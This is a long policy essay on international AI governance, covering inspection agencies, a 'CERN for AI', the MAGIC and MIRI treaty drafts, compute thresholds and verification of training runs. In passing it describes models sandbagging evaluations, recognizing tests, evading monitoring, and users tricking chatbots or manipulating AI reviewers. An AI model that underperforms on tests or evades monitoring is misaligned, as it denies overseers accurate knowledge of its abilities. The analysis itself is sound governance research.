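Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments controlled most nuclear technology in 1957. This difference is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a treaty can require a state to regulate its companies. IAEA inspectors visit privately owned power plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial chemical factories. There are also few AI companies. Belfield counted five to ten that matter, and noted that many steps in making AI chips involve one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment under export control. But companies can still obstruct inspections.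 In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, and that treaty still has no inspectorate.

Other critics say that AI is software, which nobody can count or seal like uranium. Belfield answered that training is as physical as enrichment, since it takes enormous data centers, scarce chips and a lot of electricity. He was right about training, but a finished model is a file that a thief can copy any number of times and run on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it.

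The general-purpose nature of AI models is a harder problem. Reactor fuel and weapons material differ in ways that instruments can measure, so the IAEA can check whether anyone has diverted material from one use to the other. The same AI model, however, can find software flaws for programmers to fix or for attackers to exploit. Inspectors would have to judge what a model can do and how it is likely to behave. Developers themselves are not yet good at this, as Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 showed. An agency could enforce testing requirements long before it could certify that a model was safe.

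Skeptics also doubt that governments agree on the danger of AI as they did about the bomb. Belfield replied that testing would supply the evidence. It had supplied some by late 2026, but the US government still opposed global governance of AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of the IAEA, ICAO and similar bodies, suggested another reason for doubt, which is that formal treaties were more likely to succeed when ICAO was founded at the end of the Second World War. States now tend to rely on a web of overlapping formal and informal organizations. Microsoft develops AI and has an interest in lighter rules, but its description fits what governments have set up for AI so far.

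The NPT's bargain offered states a technology that many wanted and could not easily get by themselves. Nobody has made a comparable offer for AI. Belfield proposed access to advanced chips, but many countries can already buy those without submitting to inspection, so for them his agreement would be a threat to take away access they already have. He foresaw resentment in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips. The leaders who signed the Call wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but they did not say who would pay for that access.

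The comparison is weakest on who gets inspected. The NPT mainly requires inspections of countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers admit inspectors only to civilian facilities they choose to offer. An agency that treated the United States and China the way the IAEA treats nuclear powers would miss most of the models it was created to inspect. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across such a geopolitical divide would be very difficult.

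The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better precedent than the nuclear agency. Its inspectors verified that Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and that the United States did so in July 2023. Both countries had decided to give up those weapons before they let the inspectors in. Neither the United States nor China has decided to give up frontier AI, so an agency would have to inspect a technology that both are racing to build.

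## Joint laboratories and treaties to halt development

An inspection agency would try to make the race for frontier AI safer without ending it. Some proposals go further and would move the most advanced work into a laboratory that states run together, which supporters usually call a "CERN for AI". Others would ban that work until people know how to control the resulting systems. The strictest designs need both, because a joint laboratory alone would not stop others from continuing the race.

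### How CERN works

Large particle accelerators cost more than most countries can pay alone, so European governments build them together near Geneva. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) opened for signature in July 1953 and took effect fifteen months later. It limits CERN to pure research, bars military work, and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

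A Council of member states makes CERN's important decisions. Each member sends two delegates, one from its government and one to represent its scientific interests, but has a single vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, although the Council aims for near-unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. Members pay in line with their national income. For 2026, CERN lists contributions of 1.23 billion Swiss francs from 25 members. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58% of that, but each has one vote, the same as Estonia, which pays 0.17%.

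A country that joins CERN has to contribute money but gives up little freedom. It can keep its own accelerators, and it can withhold information if sharing it would harm its security. These terms suit particle physics much better than they would suit frontier AI, because few results in particle physics have immediate military or commercial value.

CERN also plans decades ahead. According to heise's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update*, a decision on CERN's next large collider is due around 2028, and the collider would start operating in the mid-to-late 2040s. Chatham House, a London policy institute, pointed out that an AI laboratory could grow faster because it can add chips and servers in modules. The laboratory would still have to find the money and the chips.

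### Three laboratories under one name

The Simon Institute, a think tank, has catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". Some would create a center for safety research, some would create a public laboratory to compete with the leading companies, and a few would replace all other laboratories with a single one.

A safety research center with its own data centers could run experiments, whereas the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report can only assess what others have found. It could also build tests and auditing tools that companies have little commercial reason to supply. But Chatham House expected it to depend on companies for access to the most capable models, because it would not build them itself. Being behind the frontier would make it harder to recruit good researchers, and each copy of a model that a company shared would be another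 that could be stolen.

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, concluded from CERN's history that a CERN for AI was unlikely to work. He preferred a body like the IPCC, which needs fewer resources and suits research that goes on in many places at once. The UN panel's quick start suggests that such a body is feasible, but the panel has no laboratory in which to check developers' claims. A modest center could start without the companies' permission by studying models that anyone can download, since some research on how models work internally doesn't need the newest ones.

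The competing laboratory is mainly a European idea. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI, and the Brussels think tank CFG has drawn up plans for one. The main aims in CFG's *CERN for AI* are European frontier models, economic growth and less dependence on others. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* puts more weight on trustworthy AI.

Europe may have good economic reasons to build such a laboratory, but for alignment it would mean one more developer in the race. Critics expect it to stay two or three generations behind the leading companies. It could still demonstrate safer methods, which regulators might then require of everyone, but nothing in the plan would make an American or Chinese company adopt them.

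A joint laboratory would change more if it absorbed its competitors. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, described a plan in which a small but growing coalition of companies and countries would pool its work in one civilian project. The project would first secure its chips and data centers to keep thieves from taking what the partners had pooled. It would then do safety research and agree on a plan before building AI well beyond human ability. Brundage acknowledged that the idea still lacked a detailed plan that companies and governments would have reason to accept. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described a version that would put all frontier training runs in one facility and have a separate agency limit which countries could accumulate chips.

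### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the fullest account of a single laboratory. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the world's only institution permitted to develop AGI.

Member states would ban all other training runs above a compute threshold. The proposal suggests 10^24 arithmetic operations. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, since they already track the size of their customers' computing jobs. Later, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries outside the agreement. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue everywhere.

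The laboratory's researchers would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. They would try to match GPT-4's abilities with designs whose limits they understood, and would build something more capable only after proving the new design safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted there was little empirical evidence for such designs.

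Unlike CERN, MAGIC would keep most of its research secret, because a method for getting more ability out of a small model might make the largest models far more dangerous. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, staff would accept monitoring of their private lives, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Even researchers in member countries would see only results that the laboratory had vetted. Any country could join the ban and share in the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, but few countries would see the research itself.

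The proposal leaves political feasibility aside. The expected path is for the United States and a few other countries to adopt national bans first and turn them into a treaty later. *Taking control* (2023) paired MAGIC with a global cap on compute, so that the laboratory could study dangerous systems without racing anyone. The design depends mostly on the cap, because without it MAGIC would be another competitor, and an unusually cautious one that others would soon overtake.

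### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put such a ban into treaty language, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft came two years later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote fifteen articles with commentary. Their limits on training work as follows:

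| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Developer submits code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| New model, above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned |

The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the ban would begin at a hundredth of the compute at which Belfield's agency would have asked developers to notify it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times the permitted compute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict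 the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find its larger groups of AI chips and move them to declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. The rule would cover any group more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

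The threshold of sixteen H100s follows from the training limits. At a realistic speed, a group of chips just small enough to escape the rule would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

This arithmetic holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that took about 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, could continue.

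Each state would watch its own researchers and punish violations. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They called restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but considered it unavoidable. They also conceded that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed. This is a serious gap because such an approach might need too little compute for the chip controls to stop it.

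### Who would govern the halt, and when it would end

An Executive Council would run the treaty. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director-general could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Being able to change the limits would let the treaty keep up with technical progress, which fixed limits could not do.

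This speed would leave other countries with less influence. They could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. The Council would also have to approve each inspection of a suspicious site by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services, whose work the draft explicitly protects. The draft's responses to violations extend to military strikes on data centers.

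The treaty would have no end date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggested several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls exist on the misuse and spread of AI;
- a cautious development project is in place under global monitoring.

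The last condition describes something close to MAGIC. MIRI's halt would thus end with a joint laboratory, whereas MAGIC would begin with a halt.

Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketched a path that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, then adds confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come later, and the early steps would be useful even if the two governments never agreed to those limits.

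### What the campaigns ask for

Campaigners have made less detailed proposals and gathered far more support. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviors and uses, with robust enforcement. Its examples included giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human permission. The organizers considered asking for an inspection agency but left it out to attract wider support. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

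The Statement on Superintelligence followed a month later, and tens of thousands of people signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". Red lines would let companies build more capable AI within those limits, whereas the prohibition would stop the most ambitious projects altogether. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Because experts disagree widely about the risk, the choice of judge might determine whether the prohibition ever ended.

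Leaders of AI companies have asked for milder measures. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favored a body like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for red lines with enforcement. In September, the day after Guterres urged "responsible pacing" of AI, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, none of which would require a company to delay a model.

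In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted practical measures. He asked every country to license AI development, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also demanded a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. Countries could start these measures without waiting for a treaty, although a halt in a country without frontier developers would change little.

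### Would a joint laboratory end the race?

The main argument for pooling the work is that it would allow more time for safety. Companies at similar levels of ability cannot easily delay a model to do more safety work, because a rival may release one first. Brundage argued that a single project far ahead of everyone else could wait, and that it could bring together safety and security experts who now work for competitors. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has indicated that he felt a similar pressure and joined the race because he believed it would go on without him.

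A joint project relieves competitive pressure only if nobody outside it is close behind. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimated that the pause could last a couple of years. A laboratory of American allies would therefore gain little time for safety, and setting one up might prompt China to speed up.

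Putting all the work in one laboratory also creates new dangers. A thief would have to break into only one place, and if the researchers missed a flaw, no rival could find it. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, they suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure and harder to control.

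Whoever controlled the laboratory would also have extraordinary power. Scher and colleagues replied to a similar objection that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control superintelligence. That is a fair defense of a halt, under which nobody would have superintelligence, but a weaker defense of MAGIC, which would eventually build very powerful AI and would itself need to be governed. CERN gives each member state one vote, which stops any single member from dominating, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting the same vote as Estonia in a body that owned the world's most capable AI.

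### Is it too late for a halt?

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks so. He told the General Assembly on September 26, 2026 that it was "too late to call for a halt", as Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reported. He gave two reasons, the rivalry between the superpowers and the huge financial incentives of companies that already have frontier models. He proposed exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and perhaps an institution to set common technical standards. (Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested Singapore as a site for MAGIC, partly because it gets on with both Washington and Beijing.)

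Both of his reasons are political. MIRI's researchers agree that the political will is missing, but they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. The incidents of 2026 were an early test of that expectation. They led to the Call for Control and many speeches, but no government with frontier developers on its territory proposed to stop those developers. Rivalry and money would also hinder the rules Balakrishnan prefers, which include clear limits on what autonomous systems can do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. His program is easier to accept mainly because it would cost the leading companies less.

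Technical progress may be a bigger problem for the draft treaty than politics. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence through ordinary use. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could do much of the research themselves, governments would also have to control how people use them, which would be more intrusive and might not be possible. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that models are already doing much of the research. A halt that began now would have to cover the use of existing models, and the 2025 draft does not explain how to do that.

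A halt might also be hard to end. Lifting it would take an amendment, which either the United States or China could block indefinitely, for instance because it feared the other would pull ahead afterwards. Scher and colleagues doubted that a short pause would be enough for AI to do the alignment research, as some people expect, because any model able to solve the problem might not be safe to use.

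### Does a CERN distract from red lines?

Some supporters of red lines regard the CERN idea as a distraction. They say governments might fund a new public laboratory, but it would do little for safety. Merging all frontier developers under a pause would help, but they give it almost no chance, since merging rival companies is much harder than creating a new agency. They see a shortage of enforcement and political will, not of research. They want governments to agree on red lines now and then set up an inspection body. The EU followed roughly this order with its AI Act, which it passed before every technical threshold was defined, and then set up an office to work on the details.

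Defenders of a joint laboratory can reply that red lines also require research, because inspectors must be able to tell whether a model has crossed one, and many dangerous abilities have no reliable test. A safety research center could develop these tests, and Chatham House saw such a center as a complement to regulation. The EU is also an imperfect precedent, because it has a legislature and courts that can bind its members while officials work out the details, and states negotiating a treaty do not.

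The objection is strongest against a public laboratory that competes to build frontier models, which would use money, chips and political attention without restraining anyone. It is weaker against a safety research center, which could be fairly small and would make inspections more useful. MAGIC would depend on an inspection body rather than compete with it, because its monopoly would last only as long as inspectors could find large training runs elsewhere.

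## Verification: what inspectors could measure

A ban on large training runs, a licensing system, or a monopoly laboratory would each need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its commitments. Inspectors would have plenty to measure, because training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. These are the easiest things to measure, but inspectors could learn little from them about whether a model is safe.

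### What states would declare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is using chips the inspectors don't know about. For both tasks, they would compare a state's declarations with evidence from other sources. The table's estimates of the time needed to design and introduce each method come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

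| Declaration | Possible cross-check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: owner, type and location | Count them on site and compare with manufacturers' sales records | Under 1 year for a registry |
| Data centers | Satellite and thermal images | Under 1 year |
| Power use | Compare measurements with what the declared chips should draw | 1–3 years for sensors at the chips |
| Training runs | Repeat samples of the declared work | 1–5 years |
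| Test results | Run the tests again in a protected area of the developer's chips | 1–4 years |
| Incidents | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Under 1 year |

Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of these numbers, and they assumed political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. The wait does not seem to have become much shorter since then. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examined ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, and still put the quickest methods about a year away.

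*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors in a data center would check the chips' identifiers and models, confirm that the required security was in place, and read the records of large training runs. In chip factories, they could take samples partway through production to see whether the chips had the features a treaty required.

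### Finding the chips

Future chips are the easiest to track because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Monitors at a few plants could register each new chip and follow it to a declared data center.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten thought more work could trace much of the remainder, but would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

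With a tenth of the million missing chips, a developer could finish a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which Belfield's agency would require notice, in about a month. An Nvidia H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller sites and a smaller run.

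| Chips at the site | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations | Visibility from space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | Clear |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9.5 months | 29 days | Usually clear |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 9.5 months | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | None |

The last column reflects how data centers get rid of heat. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. A one-megawatt site's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cited a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records would not help much with small sites, because between 10,000 and 30,000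 data centers already draw more than a tenth of a megawatt.

These limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But their 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

A developer could also split the run between sites. Twenty buildings with 5,000 chips each would still finish in about a month if the connections between them were good enough, and each would draw only about five megawatts. Links between distant buildings are slower than links inside one, which wastes some of the chips' time, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart therefore advised governments to track the chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

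Better algorithms help a cheater more than splitting does. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumed, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. A cheater could then train it in 29 days on 10,000 chips, which is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, and two years later could do the same with 1,000 chips.

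Newer chips also do more computation with the same power, improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart used. A treaty that tracked production could keep the newer chips from cheaters, leaving them with an aging stock. States therefore have a good reason to start a registry early, even before they agree on any limits, since every year without one adds to the chips that inspectors will later have to find.

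### Checking what known chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the owner has to account for how they were used. In thirty days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm that most of those hours went to permitted work, too few remain for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The accounts never balance exactly, because developers often repeat calculations to save memory. A run they declare as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25.

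In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) described how a company could account for its computing use. It would log every job with its user, chip type and hours, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen concluded that this basic system could not verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures might limit the error to about 6%.

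Whether 6% is good enough depends on the size of the company. For an owner of 100,000 chips, 6% is the work of 6,000 chips, which would take sixteen months to complete a run of 10^26 operations. For an owner of a million chips, it is the work of 60,000 chips, which would take seven weeks, so the largest companies would need much more accurate accounts than everyone else.

The most thorough way to confirm a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves snapshots of the model at intervals, along with the data, code and settings. Inspectors pick a few stretches between snapshots, rerun them on a computer both sides trust, and check that each one ends at the next snapshot. This takes far less compute than the original run and can confirm almost everything about it. A cheater might present one long run as several short ones, so a treaty could require every run to start from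 random numbers that inspectors can reproduce.

Other methods avoid looking at the code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an early experiment that measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including when it ran training hidden inside work declared as serving users. But owners can disguise the signal. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could make training look like ordinary use if it accepted a cost increase of about 20%. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users might also fool programs that classify workloads, much as people trick chatbots into ignoring their rules.

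Physical limits on the connections between chips are harder to get around. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of about a hundred can serve users and send out little more than text. Inspectors could have the owner arrange chips in groups of about 128, with only slow links between the groups, and then check the cables. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to two years to introduce. Reinforcement learning, the practice stage that follows basic training, makes these limits less effective because much of that stage consists of the model producing answers, as it does for customers.

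If none of this settles a suspicion, the owner can unplug the chips, and a camera can confirm that they are idle. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treated a shutdown as the last resort that always works, provided inspectors know about the chips.

### Why compute thresholds decay

Regulators use compute as a stand-in for ability mainly because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, while governments, as Belfield noted, often learn what a model can do only after training or release. But as algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for.

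On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that a rule based only on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported.

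*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for most proposals that rely on monitoring compute, since it suggests that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to be dangerous. A reply on the same page pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure means Anthropic's largest models could have used more compute, and that the most dangerous abilities may still need a lot of it.

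The effect on a treaty depends on where the treaty sets its training compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the proposals that specify a limit. Two of them would require a license for training from 10^25 operations and ban it above 10^27. Those bans would not have stopped any Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. MIRI's proposed ban at 10^24 could still cover most of these models, but it would be much harder to enforce.

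Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would impose costs on smaller developers and favor rich laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, show a much smaller gap for many of Anthropic's models. But Sacks is right that each reduction in the threshold would cover more small companies, and one reduction would not be enough. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, a threshold that covers today's 10^25 models would have to be near 10^23 by 2030. A hundred H100s in a shipping container could complete a run of that size in a month.

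### Measuring ability instead

A treaty could apply its rules to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute it took. The main weakness of such capability thresholds is that nobody has a good way to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that AI improvement has no unit of fixed size, as temperature has the degree Celsius. Test scores are related to ability, but equal increases in a score need not mean equal increases in what a model can do. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

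In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a more uniform measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Companies would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss might push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks.

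Cheating is a problem for any capability threshold. A developer can test a model with weak instructions or without the right tools, and a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is below the threshold unless inspectors have enough access to try their own instructions and train the model a little further.

Anthropic proposes combining tests of the finished model with measures of its ability to escape monitoring and of the share of AI research that AI does. A treaty could do something similar, using a low compute threshold to decide which models need tests and the test results to decide what the developer must do next. A badly chosen threshold would then do less damage, but inspectors would have to test more models.

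### Obeying the rules and being aligned

Even perfect verification shows only that developers followed the rules, and a training run that complies fully with a treaty can still produce a misaligned model. Baker and colleagues stressed that a state might prove that it trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a set mark on a risk test, without anyone knowing whether the rule made the world safer.

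Inspectors cannot establish by testing that a model is aligned. A single test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but showing that it never would do so would require testing every situation it might face. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, inspectors can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 330 such tests, and companies run their agents far more often than that. A fault that appears once in 50,000 runs has about a four in five chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests.

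That calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, which is wrong if the model recognizes the tests or if a government that wants a certificate has trained it to pass them. Anthropic's tests missed the recklessness of Mythos 5 even though the company had full access and strong reasons to look for it. Scher and Thiergart considered current tests unable to assess a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do). They estimated that it would take "1–100?" years to get models that reliably refuse to help anyone break a treaty.

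A treaty could instead regulate how developers work. It could require them to:

- assess the risks before a large training run and before release;
- let outside evaluators test models, including those that only the company's own staff use;
- keep records of what AI agents do and which people can stop them;
- report serious incidents within a fixed time.

Inspectors can check each of these practices from documents, logs and interviews. The practices don't prove that a model is aligned, but they make it more likely that someone will notice when it is not. A company can comply on paper while ignoring its test results, so inspectors would have to ask what it changed in response to them.

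Some of this already happens without a treaty. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed American legislation that would require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic provides this access and these figures voluntarily, and it chose the measures. A treaty would have to make them uniform and compulsory.

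### Inspecting without stealing

An inspector who can read a developer's code can also steal it, and the trained model is even more valuable. Inspections could also expose military or intelligence work running in the same data center. The IAEA faces a milder version of this problem because its inspectors mostly measure material and do not need to know how to build a weapon.

Secrecy limits verification even when the evaluator is friendly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the removed material could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted evidence, but its readers have to take that evidence on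 trust. China and the United States would be unlikely to accept such reports on each other's companies.

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem, how to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. A device can compare the warhead's radiation with that of a reference warhead and display only whether the two match. The proposals for AI apply the same principle, letting inspectors see the result of a check but not the secret data used to produce it. The times are again Scher and Thiergart's estimates.

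| Method | What inspectors learn | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the code on site | Nearly everything | 1–2 years | They may remember and leak it |
| Slow links between groups of chips | How the chips are connected | 1–2 years | Better distributed training may get around it |
| Protected areas inside chips | The output of a program both sides approved | 1–4 years | Existing chips may not withstand attack by a state |
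| AI reviewer | A verdict | 1–4 years | Someone may manipulate the reviewer |
| Data center that both sides trust | Whether repeated work matches the declaration | 1–6 years | Each side must trust the hardware |
| Sealed device attached to each chip | Whether the chip follows the rules | 2–5 years | Factories must mass-produce new hardware |

Slow links would suit military data centers best, because inspectors would need to see only cables. Repeating training runs reveals the most about a model's development, but the computer that does it would hold both countries' most valuable secrets, and each side would suspect the other of having built a backdoor into it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing this problem by recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides must trust.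 The recording provides raw evidence of what the chips did, but other methods would still have to analyze it.

Baker and colleagues expected the technical methods to remain easy to evade until researchers had made substantial progress and outsiders had tried to break them. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues also warned that monitoring equipment could itself concentrate power. If the devices could switch chips off, for example, they wanted a shutdown to require approval from several parties.

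Giving inspectors more access can make up for much of the missing technology. They could live at a data center, with little contact with their home country, and read code until the sealed devices were ready. A treaty could begin before the engineers finish, but the two sides would have to accept the most intrusive inspections in its first years, when they had the least reason to trust each other.

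## Why climate negotiations move slowly

Inspectors can only check rules that governments have already agreed on. Nearly every government has been negotiating over the shared danger of climate change for 35 years, and some proposals for AI copy the resulting treaties. The first binding limits on emissions took effect fourteen years after the UN General Assembly opened the negotiations. Procedure, money and domestic politics account for much of that time.

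### From binding targets to self-set pledges

The UN General Assembly authorized negotiations on a climate treaty in December 1990, and delegates adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992. The treaty aims to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate and requires countries to report their emissions. It also created the Conference of the Parties (COP), the treaty's highest decision-making body, where all member states have met nearly every year since 1995. Governments left binding emissions limits to later protocols.

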